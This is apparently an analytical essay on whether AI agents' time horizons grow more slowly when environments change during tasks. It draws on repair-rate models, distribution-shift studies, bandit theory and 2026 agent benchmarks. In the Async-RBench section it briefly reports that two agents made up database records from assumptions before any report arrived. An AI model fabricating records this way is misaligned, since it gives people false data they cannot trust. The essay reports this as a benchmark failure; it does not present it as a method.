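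An invalid plan need not be fatal. Let r be the repair rate, the probability that the agent notices such a change and corrects for it. Only the remaining share of changes, 1 − r, can sink the run, so the chance of getting past them all rises to 2^(−(1 − r)t/(s·e)). Multiplying this by the chance of avoiding its own mistakes, and finding the length at which the product is one half, gives the horizon h in the changing environment:

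1/h = 1/a + (1 − r)/(s·e)

For example, suppose code changes so often that a plan has a 50% chance of surviving a 40-hour week, and the agent works at human speed, so e is 40 and s is 1. The table gives the agent's horizon in this code, in hours, under three assumptions about repair. The last column assumes that the agent repairs no changes when its static horizon is 8 hours, 87.5% of them at 64 hours and 98.4% at 512 hours.

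| Static horizon | Repairs no changes | Repairs 90% of changes | Unrepaired share halves when the static horizon doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| 64 | 24.6 | 55 | 53 |
| 512 | 37.1 | 225 | 427 |
| No limit | 40 | 400 | No limit |

With a fixed repair rate, the trend bends towards a ceiling of s·e/(1 − r). An agent that repairs nothing can't have a horizon above 40 hours in this code, even if it makes no mistakes of its own. With 90% repair, the ceiling is 400 hours. The last column has no ceiling. The horizon there is always a sixth shorter than in a static environment, so the line on a logarithmic chart is slightly lower but has the same slope.

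Whether change affects the level or the slope of the trend depends on how quickly agents improve at repair relative to their other skills. If missing a renamed function is like any other mistake, the training that halves other mistakes may well halve this one too. But developers train agents largely on tasks where the environment doesn't change, so old assumptions stay true and agents get no practice at rechecking them.

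The bend is also hard to see early on. With 90% repair, the horizon in busy code grows by a factor of 1.96 when the static horizon doubles from 8 to 16 hours, but by a factor of only 1.44 when it doubles from 256 to 512 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that agents improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, but the longest horizon at the time was o3's 110 minutes. Even with no repair, the rate of change in busy code would have shortened that horizon by less than 5%, so the comparison could not have revealed a ceiling at 40 hours.

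Faster agents help as much as better repair does. An agent that does ten hours of human work per clock hour but repairs nothing has the same 400-hour ceiling as one that works at human speed and repairs 90% of changes. Agents already work several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer steps, as METR explains. If speed kept growing in proportion to the static horizon, the trend's slope would stay the same even if repair didn't improve. But colleagues have agents too, and if everyone's agents edit the same code ten times as fast, e falls to a tenth and the advantage disappears.

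The ceiling does not depend on assuming a constant hazard. It stays at 40 hours if METR's logistic curve, with a β of 0.6, describes the agent's own mistakes instead, though the horizons without repair fall from 6.7, 24.6 and 37.1 hours to about 6.2, 21 and 35.

### Where the model breaks down

Some changes help the agent. A colleague may fix the bug it is looking for, or a new version of a library may include the feature it was about to write. The model includes only harmful changes, so it overestimates the damage where helpful ones are common. In principle, enough helpful changes could make an agent's horizon longer in the changing environment than in the static one.

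The model also measures tasks by how long they take people when nothing changes. If people take 50% longer in the busy code, a task that the model counts as 55 hours takes them about 83 hours there. The agent that repairs 90% of changes and has a 64-hour static horizon would then have an 83-hour horizon in busy code, even though it fails more often there.

When a task requires waiting, it can take far longer than the work itself. Suppose an agent that sets prices needs only an hour of work but must wait 400 hours to see how customers respond, in a market where its plan has an even chance of surviving 40 hours. With 90% repair, it succeeds half the time even if its own work is perfect. Working a hundred times faster would make no difference. The chance of success on such tasks depends much less on how many hours a human would work than on how long the agent must keep its plan valid.

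The model fits even less well when opponents respond to the agent. The equation assumes that changes arrive independently of what the agent does and that one repair rate covers them all. A rival firm will look for changes the agent fails to notice. An agent that repaired 90% of last year's price changes might repair few of this year's, because the rival has stopped making the kind the agent catches. In the equation, r would fall as the rival learns and rise as the agent does, and the trend in h would depend on which learns faster. The model would therefore need to describe the rival as well.

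### Level and slope in a forecast

METR has treated the trend's slope as the more important quantity for forecasting from the start. One of the original paper's main authors wrote in January that the numbers most worth estimating were the doubling time, then six to seven months, and the date when the extrapolated horizon reaches a working month of 167 hours, which came out at 2030. METR said the exact horizon of any particular model mattered much less. Even if all horizons were really ten times shorter than measured, every milestone, whether a working month or a working decade, would arrive only 3.3 doublings later. At the original doubling time of 207 days, that is a delay of just under two years.

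An error in the slope causes larger errors in longer forecasts, but even a one-year forecast can be far off. When Cotra made her January forecast, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. If the horizon instead doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from five hours to about 50 in a year.

We can repeat the exercise with the November figures, starting from a horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months. We use 40 hours as a round number for the working week in Faisal's news report, and the title of METR's update describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure. Starting from 20 or 80 hours would move the first row of the table by 3.6 months in either direction. A working year is about 2,000 hours.

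| Assumption about the changing environment | Months to a 167-hour horizon | Months to a 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the static trend | 7 | 20 |
| Level ten times lower | 19 | 32 |
| Doubling takes twice as long | 15 | 41 |
| Fixed 90% repair, with the busy code above | 10 | Never |

For a working month, a tenfold lower level causes a longer delay than halving the speed of growth. For a working year, the slower growth causes the longer delay. The delays are equal at 400 hours, ten times the starting horizon. Forecasts of the next year or so therefore depend heavily on how much shorter horizons are in real conditions, while forecasts for projects lasting a year or more depend on whether horizons grow at the same rate in those conditions. In the last row, the fixed repair rate causes only three months' delay at first but later becomes an absolute barrier, so someone who checked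 the forecast at a working month would probably see no reason to worry.

A temporary change in how fast time horizons grow permanently shifts them above or below the old trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, made this point about the recent acceleration. Its author noted that horizons had been doubling roughly every 3.5 months and guessed that the doubling time would return to seven months during 2026 or 2027. Even then, two years of faster growth would leave horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend, a lead of about two years. METR's latest doubling time does not yet show a slowdown.

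Suppose agents improve half as fast in changing environments as in static ones for two years, because developers train them on static tasks. They then improve at full speed once developers add change to the training. If static horizons double every 3.6 months, horizons in changing environments would end up about a tenth as long as static ones, and agents would reach milestones about a year later from then on. If developers could easily fix the cause of a slower trend today, that trend would be much weaker evidence for slow progress over the next decade.

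### Forecasters have started to look elsewhere

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used the time-horizon trend more directly than most. Its model predicts when AI companies will build an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original version anchored its estimate of the effective compute required (computation adjusted for better algorithms) on METR's horizons. In the spring, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group had switched to METR's newer task suite and added recent models.

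Even in a fixed environment, such a forecast is sensitive to the shape of the trend. There is a good argument that growth must eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do anything a person can would have no finite horizon. But nobody knows when or by how much. METR points out that changing one number in the AI Futures Project's model, which sets how quickly successive doublings become easier, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

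By August the forecasters themselves wrote of "huge weaknesses" in the method (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One was this disagreement about growth. The other was that they did not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The ceiling in the busy-code example is one reason no finite horizon might be enough. If the job involves 500-hour projects in code where the ceiling is 400 hours, an agent with a static horizon of a century could still fail at most of them. Faster-than-exponential growth on static tasks would bring the agent to that ceiling sooner but would not raise it.

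Their preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how fast uplift minus one doubles and extrapolate to the level an Automated Coder would provide. They also tried anchoring the forecast to AI companies' revenue.

The group's November forecast relies even less on the time-horizon trend. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human research team without AI. None of the five simple methods they list extrapolates time horizons. Four extend trends in AI's research judgement, self-reported productivity gains, the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, and uplift relative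 to a general index of capability. The fifth is a toy model of AI-driven progress. Most of the methods give dates in 2027, and the productivity trend gives mid-2028. The group also selected the simulated futures from its existing model that matched a new estimate of how much AI is accelerating research, which gave a median of February 2027. Time horizons can affect that result only through the existing model's settings.

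The new estimate was the biggest influence on the forecast. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on unusually deep access to the company. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters turned this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive simulations. The estimate is hard for outsiders to assess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

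This is better evidence about changing environments than a static benchmark, because engineers at an AI company work in shared code, alongside colleagues and other agents, on plans that change. If agents couldn't cope with any of that, they would speed up the work much less. But the engineers also supervise the agents. They can tell an agent when a plan is out of date, and the measured acceleration includes that help.

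In the illustrative model, uplift depends on the combined repair rate of agents and people, but a company that replaces its researchers needs agents that have a high repair rate alone. Suppose an agent notices 80% of the changes that matter and the engineer catches 90% of the rest. Together they repair 98%, which in the busy code gives a ceiling of 2,000 hours, a full working year. Without the engineer, the ceiling is 200 hours. Uplift could therefore keep growing quickly for some time even when the horizon of agents working alone was close to its limit. A forecast that extrapolates from uplift to full replacement would miss this difference.

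## What does research on distribution shift lead us to expect?

Directly testing whether horizons grow more slowly in changing environments requires several generations of agents. Machine-learning researchers have already run a similar test on simpler systems, mostly classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into categories. They tested thousands of classifiers before and after the data changed.

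Some results on distribution shift suggest that progress carries over to new conditions almost intact. For agents, that would mean shorter time horizons in changing environments, but a similar doubling time. Other results suggest that scores under the old conditions can stop predicting scores under the new ones. In that case, the doubling time on static tasks would be a poor guide to progress in changing environments.

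### Covariate shift, concept shift and drift

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs a system receives changes, but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, an agent that has mostly repaired Python programs might start work at a shop whose code is in Kotlin. The code is less familiar to the agent, but what counts as a correct repair has not changed.

In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of labels given the features. Suppose the agent approves a customer's request to return a kettle after 20 days, and the shop then cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. If another customer makes the same request in the same words a month later, the agent should refuse it.

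Either kind of shift can happen gradually. Customers might care slightly more about price each month, so the best price for a kettle falls too little in any one week for the agent to see a reason to reconsider. Over time, the errors can still become large. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that estimated flu cases from internet searches. It did remarkably well in 2008, but by 2013 it predicted twice the true number.

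The same change can be a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on what the agent sees. If the new return policy appears in its instructions, the input has changed too, and the agent only has to read it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) applies this idea to tables of data by adding background information that can stand in for missing variables. Without such information, concept shift is the harder problem, because the old data may be of little use for predicting the new answers. It has also been studied less, since covariate shift is the main kind of shift in work on images and text.

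### Lower scores in the same order

For about a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and hired the same kind of online workers to check the labels. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images, then ran a decade's worth of classifiers on the old and new tests.

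Every model they tested did worse on the new images. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Under a looser rule that accepts the right label anywhere in a model's top five guesses, it fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking barely changed, and a straight line described the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

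Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one, and each point on CIFAR-10 corresponded to 1.69. If later models had merely adapted to the old test images, their gains should have been smaller on new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost recover the original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest candidate images. People do about equally well on the old and new tests, so the extra difficulty affected machines in particular. A change in an agent's environment would have to do the same to shorten its time horizon.

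In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether this pattern was general, using more than 3,000 models and several kinds of shift. They plotted accuracy on a scale that stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, where small gains are hard to make. A straight line explained 99.6% of the variation on the new ImageNet test and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Training a model for longer or on more of the same data moved it along the same line.

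We can translate this pattern into time horizons if we assume that an agent's success rate after a shift depends only on its success rate before the shift, and in the same way at every task length. The agent's 50% horizon on the shifted tasks is then the task length at which it used to succeed at some fixed, higher rate. On the ImageNet line that rate is about 63%, since 1.11 × 63.2 − 20.2 is about 50. If β is 0.6, the new 50% horizon is slightly more than half the old one.

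Kwa and colleagues found that 50% and 80% horizons double at nearly the same rate, so a 63% horizon should too. The shift would lower the trend by about nine-tenths of a doubling without changing its slope. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach each milestone a little over three months late. The ImageNet numbers only illustrate why a loss that once amounted to five years of progress might delay agents much less, now that progress is much faster.

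The assumption about task length matters most. It is reasonable when the environment changes between test and use, because Kotlin is about as unfamiliar in a ten-minute repair as in a ten-hour one. It fails when colleagues edit the code during the task, because they make more edits during a longer repair, as in the busy-code model.

### Where the straight line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found shifts with no reliable line. Tumour classifiers that scored 95% on tissue images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. The hospitals stained and photographed their slides differently. When the researchers added simple random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images.

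They also offered a simple theory of when a line appears. A classifier has to tell two groups apart. The shift multiplies the difference between the groups by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and pushes the groups in a random direction. For a classifier that draws a flat boundary between them,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the stretched scale, on which 50% is 0, 84.1% is 1 and 97.7% is 2. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier at 97.7% falls to 91.9% and one at 84.1% falls to 75.8%. The random push hardly matters when the data have many dimensions, because it is very unlikely to align with the direction a given classifier relies on. However, the theorem requires the shift to be independent of the classifiers. If an adversary who knows them chooses the direction, the relation can be far from linear. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect a linear relation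 when colleagues rename functions than when a rival has studied the agent.

Shortcuts, which are features that go with the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere, can also break the relation. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes classifiers trained to separate things found in the air from things found on land, using training sets in which one answer mostly went with vehicles and the other with animals. The stronger this link was, the more the line bent. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with better original scores do worse after the shift. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in real data and warned that improving the original score alone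 can help less and less after a shift, and eventually hurt.

Static training tasks may teach agents a shortcut of this kind. When only the agent can edit a file, rereading it wastes time, so training may discourage rechecking as well as fail to teach it. The classifier studies can't show whether this happens to agents, but if it does, it could slow the growth of their time horizons in changing environments.

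Concept shift is another reason for doubt. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 86,000 model configurations on five tabular datasets. Concept shifts were the most common kind of shift, and conclusions drawn from covariate shift could fail under them. The straight-line relation did not hold where the concept shift was strong. However, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* reports a linear trend across 15 tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare, so the relation can hold for tabular data.

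### How large the losses are

Two benchmarks measure how much real distribution shifts reduce model performance. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) has ten datasets that test models on data from new hospitals, users, places or codebases. Wild-Time (Yao and colleagues) has five datasets and six tasks, and it trains models on earlier years and tests them on later ones. The table gives some of the results for standard training.

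| Task | Shifted test | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing method and class names in code | Unfamiliar code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Telling gender from yearbook portraits | Portraits after 1970 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Identifying land use from satellite images | 2016–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |
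| Predicting readmission to hospital | Patients from 2014 onwards | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Sorting news headlines by topic | Headlines after 2015 | 79.4% | 70.4% |

The first two rows come from Koh and colleagues and the rest from Yao and colleagues. Both teams chose datasets where performance drops substantially, so the table overstates how much a shift typically lowers performance. Koh and colleagues list several real shifts that they left out because performance hardly changed, including reviews from new users and road scenes from new places.

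A lower score after a shift may also mean that the new cases are harder for any system. To check, Koh and colleagues trained some models on a mixture of old and new data and tested them on the new cases. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst-performing region was 48.6% with the mixed data and 32.3% without it, so most of the loss came from unfamiliarity with the new cases. For agent tasks, timing people with and without the shift can similarly show whether the tasks became harder.

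These drops don't show that progress is slower after a shift, and Miller and colleagues found a nearly perfect linear relationship between accuracy before and after the shift on a version of the same satellite data. But the drops have proved hard to remove. Yao and colleagues tried 13 training methods, and none was consistently better than the standard one. Updating a model year by year raised accuracy at sorting research papers by title from 45.9% to 50.3%, but reduced it on satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. The drops also don't always grow with time. Models trained on yearbook portraits from before 1970 were more accurate on portraits from 1991–1996 than on ones from 1981–1986.

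### Results for language models

Language models learn from so much text that it is often unclear which cases are new to them. Miller and colleagues found that training on more and broader data sometimes but not always moved classifiers off the line that relates accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy under shift. The recent evidence for language models is also mixed.

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that general progress carries over to unfamiliar data. It found that how well models predicted familiar data was a better indicator of how well they predicted a set of unfamiliar code than geometric properties of their internal representations were.

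Individual shifts can be much less predictable. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other collections of sentence pairs. As OPT grew from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, its score on the original test rose from 94.2% to 96.1%. Its score on one of the other collections rose from 78.6% to 86.0%, but on another it stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

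They also removed the part of each shifted score that performance on the original test could predict. A model that did better than predicted on one shifted test did not reliably do so on another. This doesn't contradict the straight-line results, because it concerns only the variation that the line doesn't explain. If agents behave like these models, one that copes well with renamed functions may still miss a changed exchange rate. The models were small by current standards, and the team tested only this one kind of language task.

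The size of the loss also varies widely. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), rephrasing the template of a simple sentence task cut a model's accuracy from 98% to 71%, while lengthening the input in another task cut it only from 97% to 96%. *OODBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 86.7% on ordinary images but 74.9% and 58.9% on two sets of shifted ones. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested a pretrained model for making predictions from tables. Both this model and an older method were more accurate under covariate shift than under concept shift, although the two kinds of shift came from different datasets.

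These models all answer a question and stop, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents. They make it reasonable to expect that better agents will usually do better after a shift, but give much less reason to expect the same doubling time for every kind of change.

### What drift costs a learner

The systems in these experiments had mostly stopped learning by the time they were tested on the new data, but an agent that sets prices keeps learning from sales as the market changes. The theory of multi-armed bandits, which models a learner as a gambler choosing among slot machines, gives a limit on how well any learner can do under such changing conditions.

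*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) considers an agent that picks one of K options in each of T rounds. The agent sees only the reward of the option it picks, which is between 0 and 1. The options' expected rewards can change from round to round. The total change V is the largest change in any option's expected reward between one round and the next, summed over all rounds. Dynamic regret is how much less expected reward the agent earns than it would by picking the best option in every round.

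They proved that for some pattern of change within the limit V, any method has regret of at least C(KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where C is a fixed constant. If nothing changes, good methods keep regret to the order of √T. The table compares the two without C and K, so only the growth from row to row is meaningful. The percentages are the loss per round as a share of the maximum reward.

| Rounds | Nothing changes | Total change stays at 1 | Total change of 1 per 1,000 rounds |
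|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 (3.2%) | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| 8,000 | 89 (1.1%) | 400 (5%) | 800 (10%) |
| 64,000 | 253 (0.4%) | 1,600 (2.5%) | 6,400 (10%) |

When nothing changes, the loss per round shrinks towards zero as the agent gains experience. Under steady drift (last column), the loss never shrinks, so an agent that has set prices for 64,000 rounds loses as much per round as one that has set them for 1,000.

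This happens because old evidence goes out of date. Suppose the agent estimates how well a price sells by averaging its last n sales results. Random error in the average shrinks roughly as 1/√n. But if the true value drifts steadily by a total of V over T rounds, the oldest results are off by about n·V/T. With a total change of 1 over 1,000 rounds, the two errors are equal at n = 100, where each is 0.1. Averaging fewer results increases the random error, while averaging more increases the error from drift. In general, the best n is about (T/V)^(2/3), which gives an error of (V/T)^(1/3) per round and a total of V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

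Besbes and colleagues' method discards all past results at regular intervals, which with two options would be every 112 rounds in this example. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) showed that using only a window of recent results, or gradually discounting older ones, works equally well up to a constant factor. *Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) points out that the right rate of forgetting depends on how fast the environment changes, so such methods can perform worse when the rate of change is irregular or unknown.

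Working faster helps an agent, but less than in the busy-code model, where doubling an agent's speed doubled the ceiling on its horizon. If a pricing agent sees eight times as many sales between the same market changes, its loss per round only halves.

Drift also does less harm when it rarely changes the best choice. Si Salem gives the current lower bound as the smaller of V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) and √(PT), where P measures how far the best choice moves. Each complete switch between two options adds 2 to P. Suppose rewards change by a total of 8 (V) over 8,000 rounds (T), but the best choice switches only three times. Then P is 6, and the bound falls from 800 to about 219. Similarly, colleagues may edit code constantly without making an agent's plan wrong.

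### An agent can look again

A fixed classifier gives one answer and can't gather more information. A bandit learner can check an option only by choosing it, and the result is noisy. An agent repairing code can instead reopen the file and read a function's current name. It learns as much from that one reading as from a hundred noisy observations, so the bandit bound doesn't apply to this kind of change. The agent can also ask a colleague what has changed and make a new plan.

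Suppose a change ruins the agent's plan every 40 hours on average, a check takes one minute, and any work done between the change and the next check is wasted. More frequent checks waste less work but take more time. The best interval between checks is about 70 minutes, at which checks and wasted work together take up only roughly 3% of the agent's time.

That assumes the agent knows what to check. If its plan rests on a hundred assumptions and each takes a minute to verify, the best interval between checks is more than 11 hours and the overhead rises to 29%. If the agent can pick out the five that are likely to change, the overhead falls to about 6%. The repair rate therefore depends heavily on how well the agent chooses what to recheck, and we can't learn from fixed classifiers whether agents are getting better at this.

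Agents also have to check the environment, not just reconsider their own reasoning. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for agents, reports that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence. An agent that rereads its plan but not the files may confirm an outdated plan. According to the survey, researchers disagree about whether time horizons carry over to messier deployment, and it is an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

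The bandit results apply more directly to pricing, where an agent can't look up next month's demand. The agent can still read that a rival is closing its shops, which the bandit learner in the theorem can't do. But when an agent can learn how customers will respond only by trying a price and waiting, the bound limits a very capable agent as much as a weak one.

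## How well do agents cope when the environment changes during the task?

An agent that can reopen a file or ask a colleague what has changed should cope with most changes, as long as it does so and acts on what it finds. Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents do this. The most useful ones run the same agents on the same tasks with and without the change, which helps separate the effect of the change from the difficulty of the tasks. In these comparisons, agents usually do worse when something changes. The loss ranges from almost nothing to the whole score, and it depends heavily on whether the environment pauses while the agent thinks.

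### News that arrives while the agent works

*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) adapts 200 tasks from five existing benchmarks so that a main agent hands parts of each job to subagents. The subagents are copies of the same model working in separate workspaces, and the results they return can undermine what the main agent has already done. In one example, a subagent reports that some code passes its tests, and another then delivers a cleanup that changes the code. Nothing marks the earlier report as outdated, so the main agent has to work out that the tests need rerunning.

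A control program holds each subagent's result until the task reaches a chosen state, such as when a certain file exists, and then passes it to the main agent while that agent is still working. In the comparison condition, the main agent gets all the results at once after every subagent has finished. Zeng and colleagues ran nine agents on every task three times in each condition.

| Agent | Success, one batch | Success, one at a time | Response score (0–100) |
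|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.3% | 38.2% | 45.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.3% | 38.8% | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.2% | 34.3% | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.7% | 34.7% | 30.6 |
| GLM5.3 Flash | 25.5% | 20.8% | 33.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.2% | 19.2% | 26.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 21.3% | 18.7% | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.7% | 17.0% | 29.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash High | 18.3% | 12.3% | 19.2 |

All nine agents succeeded less often when results arrived one at a time, and their average success rate fell from 29.7% to 26.0%. Several of the individual drops are small enough to be chance. But if the timing made no difference, all nine would do worse only about one time in 500, or somewhat more often because they shared the same tasks.

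The fall from 29.7% to 26.0% is modest. On METR's usual curve, with a β of 0.6, it corresponds to a time horizon about a fifth shorter. Agents would make that up in about a month at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months. This is only a rough indication of scale, because nobody has timed people on these tasks.

The comparison isolates when information arrives, since the main agent should eventually get the same kind in both conditions. Batched delivery also prevents agents from acting or answering before the reports arrive. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B ended the run by giving its final answer while a subagent still held half of the plans. In the batched run, it received both halves and passed. In another task, two agents started work on a damaged database before any report came in, then made up records based on assumptions. A scaffold that blocked the agent from finishing while results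 were outstanding might remove part of the performance loss. Zeng and colleagues caution that the subagents ran separately in the two conditions, so their outputs differed for reasons other than timing.

Success rates may not show how an agent handled a change during the task, so each response also received a score. Half of the score depends on the outcome, and half on whether the agent made the necessary changes, kept work that was still valid, avoided forbidden actions and repeated the right checks. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. It scored 83 out of 100 because it got the outcome right and met two of the three process requirements that applied.

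No agent averaged above 45.1. Reference programs written for each event scored 96 to 99 on the runs of three of the agents, so impossible requirements don't explain the low scores. Replaying what these three agents would have done without the new result gave scores between 4 and 16. The agents therefore use the new result, but far less than they could.

When the environment changes, an agent can fail to notice, notice but keep to its old plan, or find the right new plan too late. Distinguishing these failures matters for the time-horizon trend because different improvements would fix them.

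### Failing to notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether agents notice a change. The agent makes decisions such as whether to reschedule a factory order, using eight measurements to choose among four actions. A hidden rule determines the best action from only three of those measurements. The agent can try to learn the rule by testing invented cases. It then decides 96 real cases in 12 batches and sees how well each decision turned out. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, a script changes the rule without telling the agent. The script replaces one of the three relevant measurements with a different one and reverses the effect of another.

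Random choices score 0 on the benchmark and perfect choices score 100. Seven models attempted the 256 test episodes both with and without the change.

| Model | Rule stays the same | Rule changes midway |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12.4 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 22.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62.5 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.6 | 52.9 |

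The average loss is 5.3 points. Since the rule changes about halfway through, the loss on the cases after the change is about twice that. Models that did better under a fixed rule mostly lost more, because they had learned more to begin with. GPT-6 Sol is the exception. It tested 99 invented cases on average when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't, and the extra testing may have made up for the disruption. An eighth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the best score with the change (67.3), but the researchers did not test it under a fixed rule.

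In the first batch after the rule changed, the six models that had learned something scored 27 points lower on average. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

Wang and colleagues also asked the agents, before the change and again at the end, which measurements mattered and in which direction. The two answers were identical in 36% of episodes, ranging from 12% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 66% for GPT-6 Luna. Weak models sometimes repeated an answer that had been wrong from the start, so the 36% overstates how often agents failed to notice a change in something they had learned. But GPT-6 Luna had learned a good part of the rule, and falling payoffs had given it a reason to check again, so its 66% is high.

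When the researchers required agents to test cases before every batch, the number of tests rose by nearly half, but the average score fell slightly. This supports the idea that an agent's repair rate depends on what it chooses to recheck, and suggests that current agents often choose badly.

### Keeping the old plan

Agents were much worse at revising a belief than at adding one. Across all eight models, they identified 34% of the changes to which measurements mattered, but only 11% of the reversals, where the same measurement came to require the opposite response. In one episode, a rising trend in a production line's output required a milder intervention before the change and a stronger one after it. GPT-6 Sol ran two tests that differed only in this trend, and the results showed the new direction. At the end, it correctly named the measurement that had become relevant but still gave the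 old direction for the trend.

An agent may also keep an old plan because it can still see old evidence. In another condition, Wang and colleagues let the agent see its past decisions and their results. Six of seven models improved, but Qwen3.8 27B's score fell by 4 points. It had almost stopped retesting earlier cases, so it may have relied on results from before the change.

When Zeng and colleagues told three agents to rebuild their whole remaining plan each time a subagent returned a result, the agents' response scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points, while the number of model calls rose by 7.5 to 10.2%. The team didn't report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so the agents may have ignored the instruction or made new plans that were no better.

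Sometimes an agent should keep its original plan when a new message arrives. In Async-RBench, the lowest response scores came from tasks in which a subagent sent the same report twice (8.6 on average) or failed at its part (12.2). A repeated report contains no new information, so the agent should leave finished work alone and not, for example, place the same order again. The scores partly reflect runs that ended before the report arrived, which count as zero. Still, an agent that starts again after every message will damage good work, and a model in which agents only repair too little leaves out such mistakes.

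### Replanning too slowly

Unlike the benchmarks above, which pause the script while the agent thinks, *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clock running while the model writes its reasoning. The benchmark, from Meta, simulates a phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. Scripted events, such as a friend proposing a different time for a meeting, change the phone's contents during the task. *Gaia2* runs on a platform, described in *ARE* (2025), where such events occur whether or not the agent is ready.

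Some tasks have deadlines. For example, the agent must message several colleagues and order a taxi if nobody answers within three minutes. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, the best model overall, failed every such task. When the researchers stopped counting the time models took to think, GPT-5 succeeded at 34.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The tasks were therefore hard even without time pressure, but GPT-5 failed about a third of them only because it was too slow.

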